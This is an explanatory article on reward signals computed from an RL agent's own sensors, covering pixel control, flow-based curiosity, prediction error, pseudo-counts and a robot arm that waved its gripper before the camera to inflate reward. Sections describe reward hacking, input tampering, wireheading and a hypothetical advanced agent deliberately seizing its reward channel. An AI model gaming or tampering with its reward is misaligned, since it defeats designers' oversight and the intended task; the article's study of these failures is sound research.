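# Rewards Computed from an Agent's Own Sensory Stream

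## What a sensory reward is, and how an agent can inflate it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score. A robot in a room has no score, so its designers often use a sensory reward, calculated from the data its cameras and other sensors deliver. Because the agent's actions affect that data, it can raise the reward without doing anything its designers would consider useful.

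### Observation, action, reward

*Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* (Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at the AI company DeepMind in which an agent controls a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The arm faces a basket 20 centimetres square, which has three cameras on it and holds a coloured block. Twenty times a second, the agent receives an observation, which is everything its sensors deliver at that step: the camera images, the positions, speeds and torques of the joints, and the forces at the wrist. It then picks an action, which here consists of five numbers: the gripper's velocity in three directions, the rate at which the wrist turns and the speed of the fingers. The arm moves, and the agent receives the next observation together with a reward.

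The rule by which the agent picks its actions is the policy, usually a neural network. Learning means changing the policy so that it earns a higher return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The world and many policies are partly random, so the quantity to maximise is the expected value of this sum, as *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) sets out for robots. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 that arrives 200 steps from now (ten seconds, at the arm's pace) adds about 0.13 to the return, while a reward of only 0.01 on each of the 200 steps before it adds about 0.87 in total. Small, steady rewards can therefore outweigh a success, which matters a good deal if the agent finds an easy way to keep collecting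 them.

The observation is distinct from the state of the world that caused it. The state includes the block's position, its weight and whether the fingers grip it, even if no camera shows these things. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses separate symbols for the state of the world, the observation and the agent's internal record of its past observations, and notes that researchers often treat all three as one for simplicity. This is harmless for many problems, but it hides the difficulty with sensory rewards. When the gripper passes between a camera and the block, the image changes a great deal even though the block does not move.

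### Rewards read from the state and rewards read from the sensors

If a designer can read the state directly, the reward can be a function of it:

$$r_t = g(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state before the action, $a_t$ the action and $s_{t+1}$ the state afterwards. The rise of the block above the floor of the basket would be such a reward, and in a simulator a line of code can look it up. A sensory reward has the same form with observations in place of states:

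$$r_t = f(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

One simple choice of f is the average change in pixel brightness from one camera image to the next. The designer reasons that a moving block changes the image, so an agent that learns to change the image should learn to move the block. But f doesn't refer to the block, so the reward tracks the block's movement only as long as that movement causes the changes in the image.

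A task reward is given for doing what the designer wants done. For lifting, Hertweck and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when the touch sensor fired and the gripper was at least 15 centimetres above the basket, and 0 otherwise. This reward also relies on sensors, but the designer picked two measurements that together come close to defining success, and the arm can hardly satisfy both without holding something in the air. A sensory reward therefore differs from a separate measurement of the world partly in degree, depending on how easily the agent can change the measurement without changing the thing measured.

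Many sensory rewards are also intrinsic rewards, which *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes as rewards that the agent generates itself. Its main example is curiosity, which here means that the agent earns reward when it fails to predict the consequence of its own action. Other sensory rewards are task rewards, such as the score from a learned model that judges from camera images how nearly a robot arm has finished its job.

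In the standard picture, reward comes from outside the agent. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this can hold even when a robot computes its own reward, by separating the agent from the robot. The agent is only the component that learns from reward. The component that calculates the reward, which Barto calls the critic, is outside the agent but can be inside the robot, much as an animal's reward system is inside its brain. Barto also doubts that there is a clean line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, and prefers a continuum. Because the agent is only the learning component, the camera, its cable and the program that computes f are all part of its environment, and its actions may be able to change them.

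### Why designers use them

Researchers usually use sensory rewards because task rewards are rare. A reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise is easy to write down, and it leaves the robot free to do the job in its own way. But an untrained arm that moves at random will almost never grasp a block and raise it 15 centimetres, and until it does, every attempt scores zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. *MARVL* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, calls such feedback "ubiquitous in practice" and a significant hindrance to training. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) says that in many real-world settings the external reward is extremely sparse or missing altogether.

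A designer could instead reward partial progress, such as the arm bringing its gripper closer to the block. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) reports two difficulties with this. Such a reward can discourage good behaviour, because a robot that must back away from a door handle to approach it from a better angle loses reward by doing so. Computing the reward also requires the precise positions of the objects. A simulator has these, but a real robot, whose only input may be an image, usually does not.

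Supplying those positions costs money and labour. The same survey describes robots that learned to open a door with a motion sensor measuring the angles of the door and its handle, and a four-legged robot whose walking speed was measured by a motion-capture system, a set of cameras around the room that track a moving body. Hertweck and colleagues used motion capture for a second task, catching a ball in a cup, solely to decide whether the ball was in. A vision program that finds the objects can replace the extra hardware, but *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) points out that learning directly from images was meant to make such a program unnecessary. People can also label each attempt by hand or tune a reward formula by trial and error, and Lee and colleagues still describe these as the usual options in 2026. Outside the instrumented laboratory,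 according to *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the robot has to obtain the reward from its own sensor readings. A reward that needs only the cameras already on the robot is therefore attractive, and a designer can carry it from one task to the next with little change.

How much harm an inflated reward does depends on how the designer uses it. A common arrangement adds it to the task reward with a weight ρ:

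$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho \, r_t^{\text{sensory}}$$

*MARVL* starts from a sum of this form, in which the added signal comes from a vision-language model, a network that relates images to text. If ρ is large enough, the policy with the highest return may never do the task. Hertweck and colleagues instead use sensory rewards to train separate exploratory policies. They train the task policy on the pooled experience, using only the task reward. An exploratory policy that inflates its reward then wastes robot time and fills the pool with uninformative attempts, but this is a milder failure than never doing the task. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* trains agents on curiosity alone, so no task reward offsets an inflated curiosity reward.

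### Three routes to an empty reward

Suppose that the arm's reward is the amount of change in its camera images, and that one more camera rides on its wrist. The reward can then rise by three routes while the block stays where it is:

- The agent seeks out unpredictable input: the arm points its wrist camera past the basket at a television showing static, and leaves it there.
- The agent changes its own view: the arm shakes the wrist camera, or swings its gripper to and fro before a basket camera so that the block keeps vanishing and reappearing.
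- The agent alters the sensor or its data: the arm works a camera's cable loose until the image flickers, or the agent, if it can reach the computer's files, overwrites the images before the reward calculation reads them.

The television is a standard thought experiment about curiosity, known as the "noisy TV". *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) calls this kind of noise "curiosity traps". Hertweck and colleagues saw their own robot arm wave its gripper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the altered sensor with a board-game program that tampers with the sensor that counts its score.

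Each case has a different fault. When the arm stares at static, the camera records the scene accurately and the program computes f correctly. The mistake is the choice of f, which rewards any change as if it were progress. When the gripper waves, the camera still accurately records what is in front of it, but the image no longer contains information about the block. A loose cable or an overwritten file breaks the connection between the scene and the data.

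### Tampering with the function and tampering with its input

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the distinction that most later work follows. They treat both the reward function and the sensors as things with settings that the agent's actions might change. Adapted to sensory rewards, their notation becomes

$$o_t = O(s_t; \theta^O_t), \qquad r_t = f(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1}; \theta^R_t)$$

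where $\theta^O_t$ describes how the relevant features of the world show up in the observation at step t, and $\theta^R_t$ describes the reward function that is actually running at that step.

Reward-function tampering is inappropriate influence on $\theta^R$, meaning influence that breaks a condition the designer assumed would hold. Typically, the designer assumes that the agent will not change the reward function's code or interfere with any human feedback that trains it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses "wireheading" for rewriting the code and "feedback tampering" for influencing the people whose judgements train a learned reward. An agent that replaced f with a program that always returns the maximum would be wireheading.

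In input tampering, the agent leaves f unchanged but feeds it misleading information. Everitt and colleagues describe this as the agent pushing $\theta^O$ outside the range of variation the designer intended. In their hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The most extreme case is the "delusion box", in which an agent encloses itself and its reward function and so controls everything the function receives.

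This definition depends heavily on what "intended range" means. An agent that turns its head changes how the world appears in its camera, and nobody would call that tampering. An agent that holds a photograph in front of the lens has, in one sense, changed less, since the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define the relation by the features that matter to the task, such as the position of the block, and not by the whole scene. By that standard, only the photograph counts as tampering. The waving gripper is harder to classify. The arm must sometimes pass in front of a camera to grasp anything, so the intended range must include some blocking of the view, and the definition leaves the designer to decide how much.

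Other papers classify these behaviours differently. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses "gaming" for behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally specified without achieving its purpose, and "tampering" for interference with the objective's physical embodiment. One of its examples of gaming is a simulated hand that hovered between the camera and an object, so that a human judge believed it had grasped the object. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts "camera-angle hacks" in the same class as reward tampering, because both alter the medium through which oversight works. Everitt and colleagues count input tampering as a special case of gaming. These labels matter less than the practical difference between the reward function and the process that produces its input. The reward function is a program that a designer can test on any image,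 but the process that produces the image takes the whole scene as its input, and nobody can test every scene the arm might arrange.

### Accident and planning

Under these definitions, an agent can inflate its reward without understanding what it is doing. An arm that moves at random will sometimes pass its gripper in front of a camera. The picture changes, the reward rises, and the learning algorithm makes that movement a little more likely. After enough repetitions, the arm waves steadily, even if its network has no representation of a camera or a line of sight. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

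An agent may discover how to inflate its reward by trial and error, but an intelligent agent could also hijack its reward channel deliberately. To do so, it would need a model of how its reward is produced and the ability to plan with that model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an agent need never have tampered during training. It could work out later that a particular mechanism had been producing its rewards, and act on that when it had the chance, like a bear that performs tricks for fish until it realises that it can take the fish from the trainer's hand. The two routes call for different kinds of vigilance. Trial and error can find only what the agent's random movements happen to reach, and the habit grows gradually, so someone watching the training may notice it. A plan can combine steps that the agent has never tried, so there may be no sign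 of tampering until it has already happened.

The rewards alone do not reveal the fault in either case. Everitt and colleagues make this precise by separating the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. For any world in which the shower's reward is false, they construct a second world in which the agent observes exactly the same rewards and the shower really is the best place to be. If the agent must allow for every such possibility, no policy can do well in all of them. Every policy's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst policy. They find this unsurprising, since they assume nothing about how the observed reward relates to the true one. An agent or designer needs an assumption, or information from outside the reward stream, to tell a lifted block from a waving gripper.

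## Choosing the signal: pixel change, image motion, prediction error or novelty

Designing a sensory reward means choosing f, the function that turns observations into a number. Most proposals measure one of four things: how much the pixels change, how much of that change image motion doesn't explain, how badly a forward model predicts the next observation, or how rarely the agent has seen anything similar. A forward model is a network that predicts the next observation, or features of it, from the current observation and the action. An agent can inflate all four signals, but a trick that works on one may earn little reward from another. A four-pixel camera is enough to show why.

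### Pixel change

Suppose that the camera's pixels form two rows of two and that brightness runs from 0 to 255. A block of brightness 80 sits at the top left, on a background of 20, and the arm pushes it to the right:

$$o_t = \begin{pmatrix} 80 & 20 \\ 20 & 20 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad o_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 80 \\ 20 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

The simplest signal is the average absolute change over the P pixels:

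$$r_t^{\text{pixel}} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_x \left| o_{t+1}(x) - o_t(x) \right|$$

Two pixels change by 60 and two stay the same, so the push earns 30. If a lamp flickers instead and every pixel brightens by 40, the reward is 40, more than for the push.

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, used pixel change as a reward in UNREAL, an agent that plays video games from colour images 84 pixels square. Their method, called pixel control, divides the central 80 by 80 pixels into a 20 by 20 grid of cells, each 4 by 4 pixels. At every step, each cell's reward is the average absolute change over its pixels and colour channels. The agent learns a separate auxiliary policy for each of the 400 cells, to maximize the change in that cell. A single network output represents all 400 policies. For every cell and available action, it estimates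 the discounted sum of future change in the cell if the agent takes that action now. Each cell's policy is to take the action with the highest estimate.

Pixel control assumes that visible changes often accompany important events, and that an agent able to produce them has learned something generally useful. Jaderberg and colleagues compare it to a baby that tries to see as much red as possible. The baby must learn to bring red things closer, move towards them, or cry until its parents fetch them, and all three skills will serve other goals. But the formula rewards pixel change equally whether it comes from a moving block, a turning camera, a flickering lamp or a screen of static.

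Dividing by the change in the whole image removes part of this problem. Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, cut an 84 by 84 image into 36 patches and rewarded the agent for the share of the total squared change that fell within a chosen patch k:

$$r_t^{\text{share}}(k) = \eta \, \frac{\sum_{x \in k} \left( o_{t+1}(x) - o_t(x) \right)^2}{\sum_{x} \left( o_{t+1}(x) - o_t(x) \right)^2}$$

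The constant η sets the scale; they used 0.05, and the example here uses 1. Each of the four pixels is a patch, and the top right is the chosen one. The push gives a reward of 3,600/7,200, or one half, and the flicker gives 1,600/6,400, or one quarter. A uniform flicker adds the same amount to every patch, so with K equal patches the chosen patch's share is 1/K at any flicker strength. A brighter lamp therefore doesn't increase the agent's reward, whereas raw pixel change rises in proportion to the flicker.

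A weakness of the division is that the size of the change no longer matters. If the top-right pixel brightens by one level and nothing else changes, its share is 1, twice the reward for the push. In a still scene, a speck of camera noise in the chosen patch can produce the full reward. The agent can also earn a high reward by waving its gripper inside that patch.

Dilokthanakul and colleagues also applied the division to features and called this feature control. A convolutional network passes an image through learned filters, and each filter's responses form a feature map. The reward is the change in one map's average activation, divided by the sum of such changes over all 32 maps in a layer. The agent learned faster with pixel patches but generally scored higher with feature maps after 100 million frames, probably because the filters needed time to become useful.

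### Image motion

A moving object changes many pixels in an orderly way. Optical flow describes that order: it is the field of displacements that carries each point of one video frame to its place in the next. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2019), in *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module*, built a reward, FICM for short, from the change that the estimated flow leaves unexplained. The computation has four steps:

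1. A network receives the two frames and outputs a forward flow, one displacement per pixel. With the frames in reverse order, it outputs a backward flow.
2. The program rebuilds each frame by fetching pixels from the other frame, at the positions to which the displacements point.
3. It measures the squared difference between each real frame and its rebuilt version, and adds the two.
4. The sum, times a constant, is the reward. The same sum is also the error that the network trains to reduce.

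With β as a fixed scale for the displacements and ζ for the reward, this becomes

$$\hat{o}_t(x) = o_{t+1}\left(x + \beta F_{\text{forward}}(x)\right), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1}(x) = o_t\left(x + \beta F_{\text{backward}}(x)\right)$$

$$r_t^{\text{flow}} = \frac{\zeta}{2} \left( \lVert o_{t+1} - \hat{o}_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lVert o_t - \hat{o}_t \rVert^2 \right)$$

In the four-pixel example, a well-trained flow network reconstructs the frame after the push perfectly, since it can copy the bright pixel at the top right from its left-hand neighbour. The reward is then zero, even though the pixels changed as much as before. No flow network can reconstruct the flicker, because it produces a pixel of brightness 120 and the earlier frame has no pixel brighter than 80 to copy. The signal therefore rewards motion only while it is unfamiliar, and also rewards changes that are not motion. The formula does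 not include the action, so motion the agent causes counts the same as motion it only watches.

Yang and colleagues first trained agents on this reward alone and recorded their game scores. FICM agents found high-scoring situations more often than agents using three earlier curiosity rewards in *Super Mario Bros.* and in four of five Atari games, and did about as well in the fifth, *Seaquest*. They also learned faster than the others to find a distant goal in ViZDoom, a research platform made from the first-person game *Doom*. Results were mixed on six Atari games known for hard exploration. FICM did best in *Gravitar* and learned faster in *Venture*, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* it did worse than random network distillation, which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. Each learning curve averages only three runs.

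The paper identifies two conditions in which the method works poorly. If the objects that matter barely move, the reward is negligible. If an irrelevant background moves faster than those objects, it draws the agent's attention. In *BeamRider*, the moving background produced most of the flow error, and the agent's network came to respond mainly to it. Even so, an agent given both this reward and the task reward scored no worse than one given the task reward alone.

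### Prediction error

A forward model also receives the action, so it can learn to expect the changes that the agent causes. With the pixels themselves as the thing to predict, the reward is half the squared prediction error:

$$r_t^{\text{pred}} = \frac{\eta}{2} \lVert \hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

This signal depends on what the model has learned as well as on the two frames. With η = 1 and an untrained model that predicts no change, the reward is 3,600 for the push (half of 7,200) and 3,200 for the flicker (half of 6,400). If the action always causes the push or the flicker, a trained model predicts it exactly and the reward falls to zero.

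Now suppose the same action produces the event only half the time. The model's best prediction is the average of the two outcomes, so some error remains however long it trains. The table compares the signals for three events.

| Event | Average pixel change | Share of top-right patch | Prediction error, untrained model | Prediction error, trained model, event occurs half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
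| Block moves one pixel to the right | 30 | 1/2 | 3,600 | 900 |
| Whole image brightens by 40 | 40 | 1/4 | 3,200 | 800 |
| Top-right pixel brightens by 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

None of the columns ranks the events by how useful they are to someone who wants the block moved. The last column shows the error that training cannot remove. According to *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), this error is why raw prediction error keeps rewarding visits to random parts of an environment.

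*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* argues that pixels are the wrong thing to predict. Its example is an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high, yet the leaves make no difference to the agent. The paper's remedy, the intrinsic curiosity module, predicts features instead, and chooses them by a separate task. One network φ encodes the observation as a list of numbers. A second, the inverse model, receives the codes of two successive observations and guesses which action came between them. Training both to guess correctly should make φ keep what the agent's actions affect and discard the rest. The forward model, here h, then works on these inverse-dynamics features:

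$$\hat{a}_t = g\left(\phi(o_t), \phi(o_{t+1})\right), \qquad \hat{\phi}_{t+1} = h\left(\phi(o_t), a_t\right), \qquad r_t^{\text{ICM}} = \frac{\eta}{2} \lVert \hat{\phi}_{t+1} - \phi(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

In the experiments each observation was a stack of four grey images, 42 pixels square, and φ reduced these 7,056 values to 288.

The leaves should then no longer contribute to the reward, because they give no clue to the action. In the paper, the features are also meant to include things that the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a car with another driver. It is less clear that guessing the action achieves this, since the other car may give no clue to what the agent just did. The agent's own body is an excellent clue, so a robot's features will very likely include its gripper, and waving the gripper will earn reward until the forward model can predict the result.

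The main test used a ViZDoom map of nine rooms, where the only task reward was 1 for finding a vest. From a start 270 steps away, the standard agent without curiosity never found the vest, while the curious agent reached a perfect score. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded fully in 66% of runs, and a version that predicted pixels never succeeded. When white noise filled 40% of the image, the agent with learned features still scored perfectly from the nearer start, and the pixel version did much worse. This supports the argument about leaves, but the noise was there whatever the agent did, so the test does not show what happens when an action switches the noise on.

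An agent with curiosity as its only reward crossed more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and learned to dodge and kill enemies. The paper suggests it learned this because dying early would keep it among scenes it could already predict. It stopped progressing near a pit that takes a sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. On the third level, further training on curiosity made a previously trained agent worse, cutting its average distance from 319 to 98. The agent could not get past a difficult point, and once everything before that point had become predictable, it received almost no reward and its policy deteriorated.

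### Novelty

In a world with few states, the program can keep a table of how often the agent has visited each one and pay a bonus that shrinks with the count N(s):

$$r_t^{\text{count}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s_t)}}$$

The first visit earns β and the hundredth earns a tenth of it. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains that the square root is justified because uncertainty about an action's consequences shrinks at the same rate, and that theorists have used such bonuses to prove limits on how far an agent falls short of the best policy.

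Images defeat the table. Even the four-pixel camera can produce 256⁴ different images, more than four billion, so a little sensor noise makes nearly every image new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derived from a density model. This is a model that assigns a probability to any image on the basis of the images it has seen. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability straight afterwards. If the model were a simple table with $\hat{N}$ sightings of this image among $\hat{n}$ in total, the two would be

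$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{\hat{n}}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat{N} + 1}{\hat{n} + 1}$$

Solving for the count gives

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho \, (1 - \rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If one more sighting raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01, or 1.94, as though the agent had seen the image about twice. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. An image therefore counts as new when the model still has much to learn from it, so the pseudo-count is related to learning progress, the fall in a model's error that results from new data.

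The density model generalises, so similar images share counts. Bellemare and colleagues checked this in *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The cars are in different places at each crossing, so the exact image rarely recurs. Even so, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in line with the real count, which ended at 1,285. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, but they kept the right order, with the starting position, which had about 140,000 visits, staying well above the far side.

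The best-known result came from *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of trap-filled rooms in which most earlier agents scored close to zero. The agent received a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N} + 0.01}$ on top of the game's reward, and within 50 million frames it learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. One run was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

This signal rewards images that are unfamiliar to the density model, whatever the cause, so its exposure to noise depends on how many different images the noise can produce. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an environment whose observations carry one of four labels. The bonus for a label seen N times before is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, so a display that switches among the four at random soon yields little reward. After a hundred sightings of each label, the bonus is about 0.1. By contrast, if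 the four labels are equally likely, a reward for surprise averages 2 bits per step indefinitely, even when the agent knows the probabilities exactly. Television static is harder for counting to handle because practically every frame is a new image, and *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* warns that static also traps agents that count visits.

### Whether the signal trains features or directs behaviour

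How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the agent does with the signal. UNREAL's 400 auxiliary policies never choose an action. The policy that plays the game learns from the game's reward, and the auxiliary policies learn by going over a store of its 2,000 most recent steps. They influence it only because all of them share the layers that process images and the layer that serves as memory. One combined loss trains the whole network:

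$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_c \mathcal{L}^{(c)}_{\text{pixel control}} + \lambda_{\text{RP}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward prediction}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{value replay}}$$

The last two terms train the network to predict the next reward and to re-estimate future reward from stored experience.

If a shimmering wall produces a lot of pixel change, the estimates for the affected cells rise and the shared layers may waste some capacity on the wall, but nothing directs the agent to look at it. Jaderberg and colleagues came close to testing this in Labyrinth, a set of first-person 3D games whose animated textures make walls and floors shimmer and pulse. Pixel control helped even there, although they did not compare it with static textures.

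Over 13 Labyrinth levels, UNREAL raised the average score from 54% to 87% of an expert human's and matched the plain agent's best score about ten times faster. On 57 Atari games, it averaged 880% of the human score, with a median of 250%, both records at the time. These figures reflect all three additions together, but a narrower comparison on three maze levels gives better evidence about pixel control. Learning to control pixel changes worked better than learning to predict them, which worked better than learning to reproduce the image. Reproducing the image sped up early learning but left final scores below the plain agent's.

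Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, later added pixel control to a larger agent that learned the 30 first-person tasks of the DmLab-30 benchmark at once. Here too, the auxiliary policies did not control the agent. Pixel control mainly sped up learning. With it, the agent needed about 2 billion frames to match the score that it otherwise reached after 10 billion. The paper also reports a gap of roughly 10 points in median score between two agents that both used pixel control. That gap measures the benefit of PopArt, a method that rescales learning so that no single task dominates.

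This arrangement protects the agent, but auxiliary policies that never act cannot lead it anywhere new, so they are of limited help when the agent has yet to find any task reward. The designer must also set the weight λ. Jaderberg and colleagues used much smaller values for Atari than for Labyrinth because the amount of pixel change differs widely between Atari games. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists the tuning of such weights as a drawback of auxiliary tasks.

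The agents that use FICM, the curiosity module and pseudo-counts do act on their signals, which is how they come to explore. So does the agent that earns the patch share. Dilokthanakul and colleagues gave it two levels. Every 100 steps, an upper controller picks a patch, and a lower controller chooses the actions and earns a mixture of rewards:

$$r_t = \beta \, r_t^{\text{task}} + (1 - \beta) \, r_t^{\text{share}}$$

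In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the lower controller moved the character to the chosen patch and then made it jump there, which only changed pixels. When the upper controller picked a patch over a ladder, the same behaviour moved the character towards a key, and the task reward led it the rest of the way. Agents with no task reward in the mixture (β = 0) scored very poorly. The best β tried was 0.75. With β = 0.25, the agent did worse than the plain agent in *Q\*bert*, a game with frequent rewards.

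An update to the paper casts doubt on how much the upper controller's steering helped. A plain agent without that controller, trained on the same kind of mixture with feature control, did about as well in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Dilokthanakul and colleagues concluded that the benefit came more from the features the signal trained than from the exploration it directed. If so, a method like UNREAL may provide much of the gain without using the signal to direct exploration.

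Hertweck and colleagues' separate exploratory policies are a compromise between the two arrangements.

### What newer agents use

Pixel control remained in use for some years, including in *V-MPO* (2019), but other ways to train features overtook it. *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared several methods on DmLab-30, including its own, which predicts learned summaries of future observations. When the task was to find objects in a large maze, the agent scored 93% of the human level with the task reward alone, 98% with pixel control and 113% with the new method. On a task set in a large natural landscape, the scores were 42%, 39% and 93%.

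DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains within it. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), its features come mainly from learning to reproduce its observations, with little influence from the task reward. Adding this reconstruction objective to the plain agent in the Labyrinth mazes lowered its final scores, but that result evidently does not hold for every kind of agent. The survey also describes self-predictive representations, which train an agent's features to predict their own future values rather than to reproduce pixels. Neither objective rewards the agent for what it observes.

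Agents that need to explore still act on novelty or prediction error. Density models turned out to be awkward: as Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the formula for pseudo-counts holds only if the model outputs proper probabilities, never lowers the probability of an image after seeing it again, and updates exactly once per visit. Their replacement needs no density model. At each visit to a state s, the program flips d fair coins, writes the results as +1 or −1, and trains a network c to predict them from the image. Fresh flips come with every visit, so the best the network can do is output their average for that state. After n visits, the square of such an average is 1/n in expectation, and therefore

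$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d} \lVert c(s) \rVert^2} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The method beat existing ones on most of nine hard exploration tasks. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) has since applied it to language models, to count how often a search through possible lines of reasoning has been in similar places. Another successor to the count, the elliptical bonus, compares a learned summary ψ of the new observation with those from the same attempt:

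$$r_t = \psi(o_{t+1})^\top C_t^{-1} \, \psi(o_{t+1}), \qquad C_t = \sum_{i \le t} \psi(o_i)\,\psi(o_i)^\top$$

The bonus is large when few earlier summaries point in the same direction as the new one. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) notes that the bonus reduces to a count bonus when the world has finitely many states and each has its own entry in ψ.

Researchers still use prediction error as a reward for robots. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes a system that learns to see by handling objects. Its reward combines the error of a vision model that reconstructs single frames with the error of a world model that predicts what follows from an action. In an example recording, the world-model error tended to rise while the robot was moving an object, whereas the vision-model error showed no such relation. But a policy trained with the raw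 world-model error also made larger and more complex movements, and the system needed an adjusted version of that reward to restrain them.

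## Preventing reward for flicker and blocked views that the agent causes

The robot's own body is often the biggest moving thing in view, so large arm movements raise a world model's error much as a waving gripper raises pixel change. A designer who wants the reward to follow the block needs a way to discount the change that the robot causes. DeepMind's "simple sensor intentions", the method Hertweck and colleagues used for the arm and basket, is a useful case because the paper reports how the arm exploited two versions of the reward as well as how it learned to lift.

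### From a camera image to one number

The method reduces each image to two numbers before it calculates any reward. A colour mask keeps the pixels whose colour lies in a chosen range, roughly the colour of the block, and discards the rest. The program then takes the mean position of the remaining pixels along each axis of the image. For the horizontal axis, let m(x) be 1 if column x contains at least one pixel of the right colour, and 0 otherwise:

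$$z = \frac{\sum_x x \, m(x)}{\sum_x m(x)}$$

A block that fills columns 44 to 51 of a 64-column image gives a reading of 47.5. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the image width, which would make the reading fall whenever part of the block disappeared. The text describes a mean, so the examples here use one.)

Hertweck and colleagues turn this reading into a reward in two ways. The set-point reward depends on how close the reading is to a target $\hat{z}$, for which they use the lowest or highest possible value. The signed-change reward depends on how far the reading has moved since the previous step:

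$$r_t^{\text{set}} = 1 - \frac{|z_t - \hat{z}|}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}, \qquad r_t^{\text{signed}} = \alpha \, \frac{z_t - z_{t-1}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}$$

With α = 1, the agent earns reward when the reading rises and loses the same amount when it falls. With α = −1, the signs swap. One mask therefore yields four signed-change rewards, for left, right, up and down.

*Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) introduced the scheme for training a separate policy on each reward. A scheduler decides which policy controls the arm for the next stretch of an episode, so a policy that pushes the block right can leave it in a good place for the policy that pushes it left. With this scheme, an agent controlling a simulated version of the arm learned to lift after about 4,000 episodes on each of 64 parallel copies, but it never learned to lift without the sensor rewards.

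### How the arm exploited the reward

In one experiment, Hertweck and colleagues removed the penalty, so the agent earned reward when the reading moved the intended way and lost nothing when it moved back. The agent quickly learned to move its gripper back and forth in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block.

If only increases in the reading count, the agent can earn more reward by passing the gripper back and forth in front of the block than by pushing it. As the gripper slides across the block from the left, it covers the left columns first, and the mean column of the visible part rises from 47.5 to 51. Once the block is fully hidden, the program holds the last reading. When the gripper moves on, column 44 reappears first, so the reading drops to 44 and climbs back to 47.5 as the rest comes into view. The two increases of 3.5 earn 7/63, or 0.11, and the return pass earns the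 same. Pushing the block all the way to the right edge raises the reading by 12 columns and earns 0.19 only once, less than the 0.22 from two passes.

The other exploit appeared with the penalty in place. When Hertweck and colleagues made part of the basket the same colour as the block, the agent still learned to lift. But as they enlarged the matching area, the agent eventually stopped learning to handle the block and instead tried to shift the mean by hiding pixels with its arm and gripper.

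### Why signed change makes waving unprofitable

To compare the reward formulas, suppose that the reading starts at 0 and then alternates between 1 and 0 at every step. The discount factor γ is 0.99, as in the experiments. Paying for the absolute change yields 1 at every step, paying for increases yields 1 at every other step, and signed change alternates between 1 and −1. The returns are

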